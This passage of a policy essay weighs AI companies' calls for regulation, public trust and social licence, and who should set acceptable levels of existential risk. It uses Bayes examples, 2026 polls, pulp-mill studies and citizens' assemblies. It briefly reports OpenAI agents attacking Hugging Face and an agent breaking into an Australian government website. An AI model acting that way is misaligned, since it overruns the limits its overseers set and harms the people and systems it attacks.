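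The warnings also come from people outside the companies. Beckstead and Ord asked governments to prepare for existential risks from AI in 2014, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, supported slowing the frontier in an interview for Information Age's *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders also supported a slowdown, but thought it was "not enough" and wanted a treaty to ban superintelligence. A ban would stop Anthropic from building what it is trying to build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the danger is serious and attacks Anthropic for racing towards it, calling its safety standards "woefully inadequate".

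Supporters' independence from the company also needs checking. Erickson traces several groups that publicised Jacob Coxon's resignation to a fund that directs an Anthropic investor's donations. This link is a reason to give those groups' support less weight, but it does not make their warnings false, and it has no bearing on the superforecasters' estimate of the risk.

### How much should a request change an official's mind?

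Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why the cost of a rule matters so much. Suppose an official starts with a 20% belief that the danger is grave. She thinks a company would ask for regulation 80% of the time if the danger is grave and 40% of the time if it is not, perhaps because it wants to burden its rivals. After the company asks, her belief should be:

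(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48, or about 33%.

Now suppose the rule would cost the company more than its rivals, so that it would ask only 10% of the time if the danger were not grave. The calculation becomes 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.08), and her belief rises to about 67%. If the company would ask 80% of the time whether or not the danger were grave, its request is not evidence of grave danger, and her belief stays at 20%.

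These percentages are only illustrative, but they show a problem with Trump's remark about bankruptcy. If the rules would ruin the companies, the companies would rarely ask for them without a strong reason, so the request would be good evidence of danger. To dismiss the request, a critic has to argue that the rules would cost the companies little or benefit them, as Sacks did.

When a company asks for rules that would cost it money, the request is better evidence that the company is sincere than that it is right. A company like Anthropic, whose founders and staff already took the danger seriously, might ask for such rules even if it were wrong. If the official raised the 10% figure to 30% to allow for honest mistakes, her belief after the request would be 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.24), or 40%.

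She also should not count each company's support as a separate piece of evidence. Three independent requests of the first kind, each twice as likely if the danger is grave, would raise her belief from 20% to 67%. But Altman and Musk were responding to Amodei's essay, and all three companies might save money in a joint slowdown, so their agreement should raise her belief much less.

The same reasoning applies to companies that oppose regulation. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if AI companies slowed down. Suppose the company would speak against a slowdown 80% of the time if the danger is grave and 95% of the time if it is not. Huang's opposition would then lower the official's estimate of the probability of grave danger only from 20% to about 17%.

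### Who would bear the cost?

An official can start estimating these figures for a real company with what the requested rule would cost it. Amodei's June proposal would expose Anthropic to a real loss, because the government could block its most valuable products. The company had experienced this in June, when export controls took two of its models offline for a couple of weeks. But Anthropic already does much of the testing it wants the law to require, so compliance would probably cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

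Liability is a useful check because a company cannot easily pass it on to competitors. Erickson complained that the September essay did not mention it. Amodei responded in November that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Both positions would be to Anthropic's disadvantage, which counts against the claim that it wants federal rules as a shield. However, he favours liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care. The European Union's rule is stricter. From 9 December, it treats software as a product, and the maker can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless.

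OpenAI's request is weaker evidence that the company is worried about the risks. Altman asked for "consistent" rules, much as the company had when it commented on SB 53, and a single federal standard could save OpenAI money if it replaced stricter state laws. His support for a joint slowdown is somewhat better evidence, because Karpf describes Anthropic as ahead in the race and a slowdown might leave OpenAI in second place. But OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face attack, which may partly explain his support.

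Nvidia and Meta would save money if legislators took their advice. They could still be right, but their assurances deserve as much skepticism as a company's request for regulation that would hurt only its rivals.

### Does the company act before anyone makes it?

Sacks's challenge to companies to slow down without permission is a fair test if officials apply it to measures that help even when only one company takes them. Letting in outside evaluators, reporting incidents and improving security all meet that condition, but a long pause may not.

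Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, although critics dispute the independence of METR, the group Amodei suggested. The training delay gives competitors at least six weeks to catch up, a real but modest sacrifice, particularly because smaller-scale research continues. Karpf's point about the share sale counts against the company. Amodei has asked society to treat the danger as urgent, but his company has so far given up much less than he thinks the industry should.

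According to Erickson, Altman committed OpenAI to the same kind of evaluators within a day of the September essay. OpenAI has also published incidents that embarrassed it, without waiting for a law. But it was slow to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, and it didn't need an agreement with competitors to warn promptly.

Companies that oppose regulation often say that voluntary action is enough, so officials can check whether they take any. Signing the September accord is weak evidence, because a company gives up little by signing. A company that let an auditor publish unfavourable findings, or held back a profitable model after a bad result, would provide much stronger evidence that voluntary measures work.

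### Does its lobbying match its statements?

Anthropic's success in weakening SB 1047 is hard to reconcile with its 2026 demand that governments act before a disaster. Amodei's explanation that the risks are now clearer is plausible, and the company has backed its new position by donating to a group that supports stronger safeguards. The next test will come when legislators draft a bill with specific penalties. If Anthropic publicly praises the bill's principles while privately asking for exceptions, officials should give its warnings less weight.

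The mismatch is larger at OpenAI. Altman welcomed federal safety rules, but the company opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and its president, Greg Brockman, is a major backer of a political network that favours lighter regulation. Brockman's donations are not the company's, and OpenAI could reasonably prefer federal rules to state ones. Still, an official who heard only Altman's statement would be misled about what OpenAI's leaders are funding. Altman also said in September that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption, so it matters whether OpenAI was among those that reportedly sought one in October.

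Andreessen Horowitz does well on this test. It opposed SB 1047 and helps fund the same network as Brockman, so its spending matches its public position. Nvidia's chief executive has likewise been open about wanting faster development. Their consistency suggests that they sincerely oppose a slowdown, but it is weak evidence about whether AI is safe, because both would have a financial reason to oppose a slowdown even if the danger were grave.

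## How does industry's role affect public trust and social licence?

Most people don't have the time or records to compare a company's lobbying with its public statements, as an official can. They have to decide with much less information whether to trust the company and any rules it helped write. If they don't, they can delay even a lawful project through protests, boycotts, lawsuits and votes. Executives in mining and other polluting industries faced this problem in the 1990s and began to say they needed a "social licence to operate".

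### A phrase from polluting industries

In 1996, a mine's waste dam failed in the Philippines, and toxic mud buried a village. In a poll that year, Americans ranked mining last of 24 industries, behind tobacco. James Cooney, an executive at Placer Dome, the Canadian company involved in the mine, told World Bank officials in March 1997 that the industry had to win a social licence from local people as well as permits from governments.

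*Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’* (Vanclay, 2026) shows that the term predates Cooney, whom many accounts credit with inventing it. Vanclay found it in a doctoral thesis on education and a speech by a Shell executive, both from the first half of 1996, and neither the student nor the executive thought it needed explaining. But its meaning was less settled than this suggests. When managers at the forestry company MacMillan Bloedel looked for a definition in the late 1990s, they found none and wrote their own: "meeting social expectations beyond the law".

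Two mining consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, later gave the term more structure. As Boutilier and Thomson explain in *Modelling and Measuring the Social License to Operate*, they began with a study of how acceptance of one mine changed over 15 years. Their model has four levels:

| Level | How local people see the project | What would raise it to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld or withdrawn | They reject it | Legitimacy: the company deals with people according to local laws and customs |
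| Acceptance | They tolerate it | Credibility: the two sides negotiate clear agreements about what each will do, and people believe the company |
| Approval | They support it | Trust: after working with the company, people are willing to depend on it even though it could harm them |
| Psychological identification | They feel that it is partly theirs | |

A project can also lose its licence. The consultants tried to measure a mine's position by asking representatives of local groups how much they agreed with about two dozen statements. Vanclay thinks nobody should measure social licence, because it is only a metaphor for a relationship that keeps changing. A company probably should not always aim for the top level, since people who feel that a project is their own may stop checking whether it is safe.

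### Why pulp mills did more than the law required

In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) investigated whether social pressure changes what companies do. They studied 14 mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that made bleached pulp for paper, and held about 70 interviews with managers, regulators, campaigners and others. The pulp industry was a hard test of social pressure because profits were unreliable and customers rarely paid extra for a cleaner product.

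The study describes three licences that a mill needs: a legal licence from regulators and courts, an economic one from investors and customers, and a social one from neighbours and campaigners. On average, the mills discharged about 37% of the water pollution that their permits allowed. Some of the difference was a safety margin to avoid penalties, but other spending had little to do with the law. One mill spent $13 million on an odour-control system that no law required. It had been receiving at least 300 complaints about the smell each year. When the researchers visited, it had received about 50 so far that year.

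Managers compared goodwill to money in the bank that a mill could draw on after a spill. One mill with a "zero bank account" faced strong local opposition to a new waste dump and might have had to ship the waste a long way by barge.

Social pressure also led to stricter laws. In 1988, scientists found dioxins, a group of highly toxic chemicals, in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia. Greenpeace campaigned against the mills, and the province tightened its rules. The highest release from any mill in the province fell from 6 kilograms of chlorine compounds per ton of pulp in 1991 to about 0.7 in 1998.

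The researchers could not quantify social pressure, so they could not separate its effect precisely from that of the law, but they did compare two mills in the same American state, under the same regulations. The cleaner mill stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of office workers and several environmental groups, while the dirtier one was the main employer in a small, isolated town. Elsewhere, people in places with few jobs called a mill's stench "the smell of money".

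Mills responded most readily to harms that people could see or smell. One mill worried about the steam from its chimney, which was 99.5% water, because thousands of motorists passed it every day. Dioxin was invisible, and it became a public issue only because laboratories could detect tiny amounts and people had already heard that it was toxic. An AI company under similar pressure might work hard on the mistakes its customers complain about but neglect a dangerous ability in an unreleased model they don't know about.

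Cost was another limit. One Canadian company invested early in chlorine-free bleaching, lost money when buyers would not pay more for the pulp, and replaced its managing director. Gunningham and colleagues conclude that companies will rarely make very expensive improvements unless the government requires their competitors to do the same. Companies make a similar argument about slowing down AI.

Governments can make social pressure more effective by giving people information and legal rights. In New Zealand, a new law let residents challenge mills' permits, and one mill received 169 submissions. In British Columbia, managers worked to stay off a published list of polluters because the public was less forgiving than the regulator.

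### How companies use the idea to manage opposition

Goodwill can also give a company an advantage over its regulator. One mill manager told Gunningham and colleagues that if a company wins over local people, "they will stand in front of the regulators on your side". In that case, environmental groups had backed the company's plan to clean up a polluted site and helped it reach a settlement that saved it millions of dollars. The public may have benefited too, but a company could also use such support to defend a bad plan.

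Owen and Kemp (2013), in *Social licence and mining*, argue that the mining industry adopted the idea of social licence in response to opposition, to keep itself viable. Some early supporters of the idea were frank about this. Vanclay quotes Mark Goyder, who ran a British inquiry into the future of business in the 1990s, as writing that a business with good measures of its performance could "show what it is achieving and thus avoid regulation".

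Breakey (2023), in *The Social Licence to Operate*, describes two ways companies abuse the term. A company may hold a town hall meeting or obtain a certificate, then announce that it has a social licence. Or it may study how badly it can behave before people protest, in which case it only has to avoid a scandal. The human rights institute IHRB insists in *Business and Society* that a company can never award itself a social licence and needs the consent of the people it affects. Vanclay adds that a lack of protest does not prove consent, because people may not know about the danger or may think that nobody would listen.

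Campaigners can also misuse the idea of social licence. Breakey warns that a community may be badly informed, selfish or swayed by a noisy minority, and that nothing obliges it to consider new evidence. A company that has followed the law may then lose its investment because opinion has shifted. The philosopher Tim Dare, whose paper Breakey introduces, concludes that public acceptance is one consideration among several and cannot settle whether a practice should go ahead. This seems right, because public acceptance of a reactor does not affect whether its cooling system works.

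### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust in a company or regulator is different from its trustworthiness, which depends on whether it is competent, honest and likely to keep its promises. The two can change independently. An advertising campaign may increase trust in a product without making it safer, and a regulator may hire better inspectors without gaining public trust.

Public trust is dangerous when the facts don't justify it. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, people kept boarding the aircraft because they trusted the airlines, Boeing and the FAA, and did not know that the FAA expected more crashes unless the aircraft was repaired. If the public had been less trusting, the aircraft might have been grounded before the second crash.

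Too little trust can also do harm. If a regulator were as widely distrusted as the Atomic Energy Commission was in the early 1970s, some people would ignore its warnings about an engineered pathogen and put others at risk.

Industry advice can make a rule better but less trusted. Engineers may correct a serious technical mistake in a draft, but people who learn that their company was involved may assume it weakened the rule. A famous executive's endorsement can also lead the public to believe that a weak rule has solved the problem. Public confidence alone is therefore an unreliable measure of a regulator's work.

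Openness about who gave advice can help build public trust. *Experts alone can't handle AI*, a Nextgov article by three University of Wisconsin–Madison researchers, says that technology companies' advice to regulators is not always a problem, especially if the companies are open about their conflicts of interest. But independent audits could give people a better reason for trust, because disclosing a conflict only warns them to be careful and does not show whether the advice is correct.

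### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). This was about two weeks after Amodei called for the leading companies to slow down together. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results:

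| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none |
| Requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| What American AI companies should do about powerful systems | 30% stop developing them until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% slow down |

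The result on safety standards is more convincing than most poll findings of its kind because the question mentioned a drawback, slower development. But it did not say how much slower, or who would write the standards. Some respondents may have imagined a government agency, and others a private body that the companies helped to set up.

The 73% who were concerned about human survival did not necessarily think extinction was likely, since a person who put the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably be very concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

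Other pollsters found similar attitudes with different questions. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published on 8 October, reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought it was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

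The public also wants things that may conflict with safety. Claims Journal reports that 81% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll put safety before innovation, but 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China. The poll did not establish whether they would choose safety or staying ahead of China if they could not have both. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought it extremely or very important to compete with China.

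The September warnings do not seem to have caused the public's general pessimism about AI. The share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed from March, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime.

### Distrust of companies and of government

People who want strict rules do not necessarily trust the government to write them. In the March poll, 74% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. But in a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, and Fox has found similar results since 2023. The AP-NORC poll found that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI, and few people thought either main party had an advantage on the issue.

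In 2020, the Wisconsin researchers asked Americans how much they trusted Facebook and Congress to keep society's best interests in mind in developing AI. Only 9.5% mostly or very much trusted Facebook, and 8.5% said the same of Congress. In the same survey, 65% thought that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology, and about 28% agreed that scientists should be able to do research without consulting the public. These figures are old, and the questions differ too much from those in the 2026 polls to show whether trust in companies has risen or fallen.

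Distrust of Congress makes it harder to restore confidence by taking decisions away from companies. A rule that officials wrote without industry's help might still be unpopular, and could contain technical mistakes that made people trust the officials even less. Some of the 86% support in response to Quinnipiac's question may be due to the word "independent", which suggests a body that neither companies nor politicians control.

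Two days after Quinnipiac finished its interviews, the White House and six AI companies agreed that the industry would largely police itself, so the poll did not measure the public's reaction to the agreement. But the agreement relies on the companies' promises, and it starts at a disadvantage because 74% of the public has little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

None of these polls shows that industry's role in regulation causes the distrust. People may dislike AI executives because they fear for their jobs or blame data centres for their electricity bills. Researchers could test this better by describing the same safety rule to randomly assigned groups, telling one group that company engineers had advised on it and another that university scientists had. Any difference in trust would then be due to who gave the advice. They could also vary whether an outside auditor had checked the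 advice, to see whether an audit offsets any distrust of company engineers.

### Harvard's sunlight experiment

In the early 2020s, researchers at Harvard University lost a dispute over social licence even though their planned test posed almost no physical danger. They wanted to study a form of geoengineering in which aircraft or balloons would spread particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Their experiment, SCoPEx, would eventually have released a small amount of mineral dust from a balloon. The first flight, planned for 2021 from a space centre near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust.

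Harvard had appointed an outside advisory committee to review the project. But in February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the Indigenous Saami people of northern Europe, joined Swedish environmental groups in asking for the flight to be cancelled. They complained that the researchers had arranged it without consulting the Saami or the Swedish authorities. They also objected to the technology itself, which they thought could have catastrophic consequences and weaken efforts to reduce emissions.

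The committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had discussed the project with people in Sweden. The flight never took place, and in March 2024 Harvard announced the end of the experiment.

The researchers knew far more than their opponents about what the balloon would do, but this did not resolve the dispute, because the Saami Council mainly objected to what the research might lead to. It was reasonable to raise this concern early, when stopping is still easy. The advisory committee could examine the project's safety and ethics, but it could not consent on behalf of people nobody had asked.

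However, the outcome was not clearly fair to everyone. The Saami Council could speak for the Saami, but not for people in hot countries who might one day want to know whether the technology works. Its refusal also affected only a team that was willing to listen. In 2022, the founder of an American start-up released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. As with DNA companies that screen their customers, the burden of social licence falls most heavily on the groups that take it seriously.

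### Can people grant a licence for an existential risk?

A mining company can usually identify the people who live near its mine and may be able to negotiate with them. An existential risk affects everyone alive, so no local agreement can cover it. A town might welcome an AI data centre for its jobs and tax revenue, but people everywhere would share the danger. National opinion is also too narrow. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American poll would leave out most of the people at risk.

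People not yet born cannot accept or refuse anything. Others can speak for them, but nobody can check whether they would have agreed. The top levels of Thomson and Boutilier's model do not apply to future people, because they cannot negotiate with a company or build trust by working with it.

Timing is a more serious problem. Vanclay describes social licence as a continuing relationship, in which a community can withdraw its acceptance if a company behaves badly. This threat gives the company a reason to behave well. The pulp mill that spent $13 million on odour control did so after years of complaints. An extinction-level accident would leave nobody to complain, so people would have to withdraw their acceptance beforehand, in response to warnings and small failures.

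Gunningham and colleagues found that social pressure works poorly when people cannot detect a harm or trace it to a particular company. Both problems arise with unreleased AI models. OpenAI took weeks to learn that its agent had broken into an Australian government website. Laws that require companies to disclose incidents would therefore strengthen social pressure as well as official oversight.

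To withhold social licence, people also need to be able to refuse something that AI companies need. Customers can leave a company, but each has little effect alone, and many use AI because their employer or school expects it. Continued use is therefore weak evidence of consent. Local planning decisions may give people more power, because AI developers need large data centres. Claims Journal reports that 72% of Americans would oppose a new data centre in their community, up from 65% in March. But much of this opposition comes from concern about electricity prices. If a company solved that problem by building its own power station, it might win local acceptance without making its models any safer.

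Social licence can be more useful for refusing a technology than for authorising it. Nobody can show that humanity has accepted an existential risk, but widespread opposition is easier to detect and can push governments to act while they still have time. In a paper that Breakey introduces, Umair Ghori and Tarisa Yasin make a similar proposal for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Where governments have not acted, Ghori and Yasin want campaign groups to state clearly which weapons lack a social licence, to build pressure for national and international law. They still think law will be necessary, because a developer that does not care about its reputation can ignore public disapproval.

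## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Public opposition can push a government to act, but officials still need a limit on how likely a catastrophe can be before the law forbids a product. Developers, regulators, outside specialists and ordinary citizens all have some claim to set that limit.

Suppose a surgeon knows that a back operation relieves pain in 80% of cases and leaves 1% of patients unable to walk. The surgeon does not know better than the patient whether the relief is worth the risk, because that depends on how much the patient minds the pain. Similarly, an engineer who can estimate the chance that people will lose control of an AI model has no special authority on how much danger others should bear for new medicines or cheaper software. Engineers may have thought about the question for longer than most people, but those who choose to build a technology also tend to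 value it more. And nobody can opt out of an existential risk the way a patient can refuse surgery.

This suggests that experts should estimate the probabilities and the public or its representatives should choose the limit, though experts cannot keep values out of their estimates completely.

### Why expert advice involves value judgements

The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they concluded that the first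 atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner considered the objection that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. This answer is not fully convincing, because the scientist could give a range and leave the decision to someone else. Douglas argues more convincingly in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make many uncertain choices before they have any probability to report, and that the officials who receive the final number never see those choices.

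Her main example is a study of dioxins, toxic chemicals that pulp mills released. In 1978, scientists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats fed dioxin, and regulators relied heavily on it. Pathologists re-examined the rat liver slides twice, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the paper industry's request in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review disagreed on how to classify some slides, so they decided by majority vote. The new count made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its rules.

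These pathologists may all have been honest. Calling every borderline growth harmless will leave some real cancers uncounted and may give the public too little protection, while calling them all cancerous may make companies pay for needless controls. A pathologist cannot tell from the slides which mistake is worse. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because other liver damage identified the rats given higher doses.

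Choosing the size of a study involves a similar choice about risk. Dow's scientists used about 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, the group would have half an extra case on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance. Similarly, the 2025 laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with the steps of building a virus had about 75 people in each group. If a model enabled one extra novice in a thousand to succeed, a trial of that size would almost certainly miss it. Anyone who calls the model safe on such evidence is deciding that an effect too small for the trial to detect doesn't matter.

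Douglas allows scientists to use their values to decide how much evidence to demand, but not to believe whatever suits their politics. A scientist's wish that dioxin were harmless is not evidence that it is. If anything, inductive risk gives experts a duty to disclose their borderline judgements and show how different judgements would change the result. It does not give them authority over the final decision.

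### Advisers who widen the choice and advisers who narrow it

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. classifies advisers by how they affect the decision-maker's options. In his analogy, described in American Scientist, a visitor asks a local where to eat. A local acting as a "pure scientist" explains what makes a healthy diet, and a "science arbiter" answers whatever the visitor asks. An "issue advocate" recommends a favourite restaurant, while an "honest broker" describes all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose. Pielke defines the honest broker's task as an effort to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in Adler 2007, *Devaluing Science*).

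Pielke does not object to open advocacy. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he adds that a government may not need an honest broker if advocates on different sides together cover all the options. He is more critical of the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a political preference as a scientific finding.

A developer who tells legislators that tests prove a model is "safe enough" to release is acting as a stealth advocate, perhaps without realising it, because deciding how safe is enough is a value judgement. An honest broker would estimate the risks and benefits of releasing the model now, releasing it only to vetted customers, waiting six months or never releasing it. A company can supply much of that information, but it will struggle to be neutral about never releasing its model.

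### Why a developer's own limit is too high

Even a perfectly honest developer with accurate estimates would accept too much risk if it considered only its own gains and losses. Suppose a product will bring a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if it causes a disaster. The gamble breaks even when the probability of disaster is G ÷ (G + L). The figures below are invented for illustration:

| | The company | The world |
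|---|---|---|
| Gain if all goes well | $0.5 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Loss in a disaster | $2 trillion, everything its shareholders own in it | 8 billion lives at $1 million each, or $8,000 trillion |
| Break-even chance of disaster | 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 20% | 5 ÷ 8,005 = about 0.06% |

The company would accept a risk about 320 times as high as the world should. At a 10% chance of disaster, it would expect to gain $0.25 trillion, while the world would expect to lose nearly $800 trillion. This is because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, however many people die.

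The exact numbers depend on assumptions that people can reasonably dispute. A value of $10 million per life would lower the world's limit to about 0.006%, and counting future generations would lower it further. If the technology were worth $500 trillion to the world, perhaps because it cured most diseases, the limit would rise to about 6%, still well below the company's 20%. This gap is a reason to worry about laws such as California's SB 53, which lets each developer write its own safety framework.

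Executives have more to lose than their company's shares, because they and their families would die too. This partly weakens the example. An executive who believed a product had a 20% chance of killing everyone would have to be very reckless to release it for the money.

But executives would still be weighing a few lives they care about against unusually large personal rewards, including wealth and a place in history. Suppose an executive thinks dying along with their family would be nine times as bad as the product's success would be good. They would accept a risk of up to 10%, which is still 160 times the world's limit.

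Competition weakens the objection further. An executive may believe that rivals will create a 10% chance of disaster anyway, and that joining them would raise it only to 10.5%. Staying out would then do little to protect the executive's family, so the extra half a percentage point may seem worth accepting for success. That increase is eight times the world's limit in the example, and several companies could each add to the danger by reasoning the same way.

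### The case for company leadership

In her 2018 talk *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, Jade Leung used a version of this objection as part of a broader argument. She noted that companies "rely on the world existing", along with working markets and stable societies. But her main reasons for wanting companies to lead the early stages of AI governance were speed, knowledge and reach. She argued that legislation treats a technology as if it will not change, and that officials who do not understand the technology tend either to restrict it out of fear or to act too late. Companies see new developments first and already operate across borders, while a state's authority mostly ends at its own.

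Leung expected companies to behave well because bad behavior would hurt their profits by bringing costly regulation and angering customers or employees. Her example was DNA companies that began screening orders voluntarily before the US government adopted a policy on it. This is a good example of companies acting first, but a careless supplier could ignore a voluntary scheme.

In a comment on *Why companies should be leading on AI governance*, one reader objected that Leung had made a straw man of regulation. Modern regulators do not have to write a rigid rule for each version of a technology. Society and government can set broad principles and let specialists fill in the details, or a regulator can let a company choose its own methods if it shows they are safe. The law can also make senior managers personally responsible. The reader cited Britain's fertility and nuclear regulators as good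 examples.

This reply answers Leung's point about speed, since a principle such as "keep the yearly chance of a fatal accident below one in a million" does not go out of date when engineers change the design. It is a weaker answer to her point about knowledge, because the regulator still needs people who can tell whether a company has met the standard. Two or three years after the talk, another commenter thought growing government activity had weakened the case for company leadership, though companies might still be best placed to help develop technical standards.

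Leung herself said that companies could not govern AI alone. When someone in the audience objected that AI companies are not democratic, she suggested that faster and better-designed governance might be worth some loss of democracy. She also admitted that she had no solution for what people could do if a company made the wrong choice. Her argument is therefore a good reason to let companies propose tests and safeguards, but not to let them choose how much risk everyone else must take.

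### The case for democratic control

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that ordinary citizens should have a say in both research on existential risk and the policies based on it. Researchers' proposals would need approval from citizens' assemblies before governments adopted them. Their idea of democracy goes beyond voting and requires that people with varied backgrounds have equal power and discuss a question before deciding it.

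Advocates of democratic decisions about acceptable risk give three reasons. The first is that humanity's survival is a shared project, so excluding anyone from decisions about it requires a compelling argument. The second is that diverse groups make better judgements. Advocates cite theoretical work in which a diverse group of problem-solvers outperformed a group of individually better ones. The third is that democracies can restrain extreme plans, because voters are unlikely to approve a policy that might kill them.

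The first reason is the strongest, and it holds even if citizens are no wiser than experts. The strength of the second depends on the problem. Diversity helps when people make different mistakes that others can spot, but a large group that knows nothing about a model's hidden abilities may all make the same mistake. Diversity is more useful for choosing a limit on risk, because people need to hear how a danger would affect lives unlike their own.

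In support of the third reason, Cremer and Kemp point out that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war. This record is encouraging, but it involves dangers that voters had seen before. A government that fears losing the next election has a reason to prevent a famine, but there would be no election after human extinction.

### Secrecy and emergencies

Some decisions cannot wait for a public debate. If AI agents were spreading through hijacked computers, officials might have only hours to choose which networks to shut down. Other decisions involve facts that would be dangerous to publish, such as which genetic changes would make a virus deadlier. In both cases, a small group of specialists with legal authority will probably do better than an assembly that meets over several weekends.

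Governments have also abused this argument. Cremer and Kemp write that the threat of sudden nuclear war led the United States to build an extensive system of secrecy and to give the president sole power to order a nuclear attack. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which countries that gave their leaders more emergency powers suffered more deaths, even after the researchers accounted for the severity and size of the disaster. This may be partly because weaker governments rely more on emergency powers, but the result gives little support to the idea that such powers save lives.

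Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes a sensible compromise in which citizens decide in advance how much risk to accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Specialists would diagnose the problem and act within those limits, and citizens would later review whether they had done so. That review would come too late for an existential catastrophe, so the limits set in advance matter most. Officials could keep the details of a dangerous virus secret while publishing the probability of disaster at which they must stop an experiment.

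### What citizens have said about AI

In a citizens' assembly, members chosen partly by lot have time to question experts before they make recommendations. Organisers have held several such exercises on AI, but none of those described below set a limit for existential risk.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on an assembly that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. Of the 734 who answered a survey, 177 were willing to attend, and a weighted draw selected 40 of mixed ages, education and political views. The participants agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. They also wanted limits on AI systems' power to make decisions by themselves.

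In the survey before the assembly, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Yet the assembly's five main issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, the labelling of AI output, and responsible use. Its members may have thought these issues were more urgent, or may not have heard enough about extreme risks to discuss them.

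An assembly can depend for its information on experts with a stake in the outcome, just as a regulator can. The EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, organised this assembly, helped to fund it and supplied a leading expert speaker. One of the proposals was for lasting public funding of AI research, with EPFL among the examples. Members rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and on average left with a more favourable view of AI, and they may have been right on both counts.

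An audience at Harvard University moved in the opposite direction. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The attendees chose to come, so they were not a representative sample of the public. Still, the two events suggest that organisers' choice of speakers could influence the risk limit an assembly sets.

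Companies have taken part in such exercises too. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum with 503 people from the United States and India, held in collaboration with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants preferred to use AI agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve each final action. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another exercise, on Colorado's AI law, with control groups of people who did not take part in the discussions. These groups help researchers separate the effect of the discussions from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

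More assemblies may follow, as an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). To be useful on existential risk, an assembly would need speakers who disagree with one another and a specific question, such as what yearly chance of extinction could ever be acceptable and for what benefits. An elected legislature should then adopt or reject the answer, because voters can remove legislators but not assembly members drawn by lot.

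### If the public accepts too much risk

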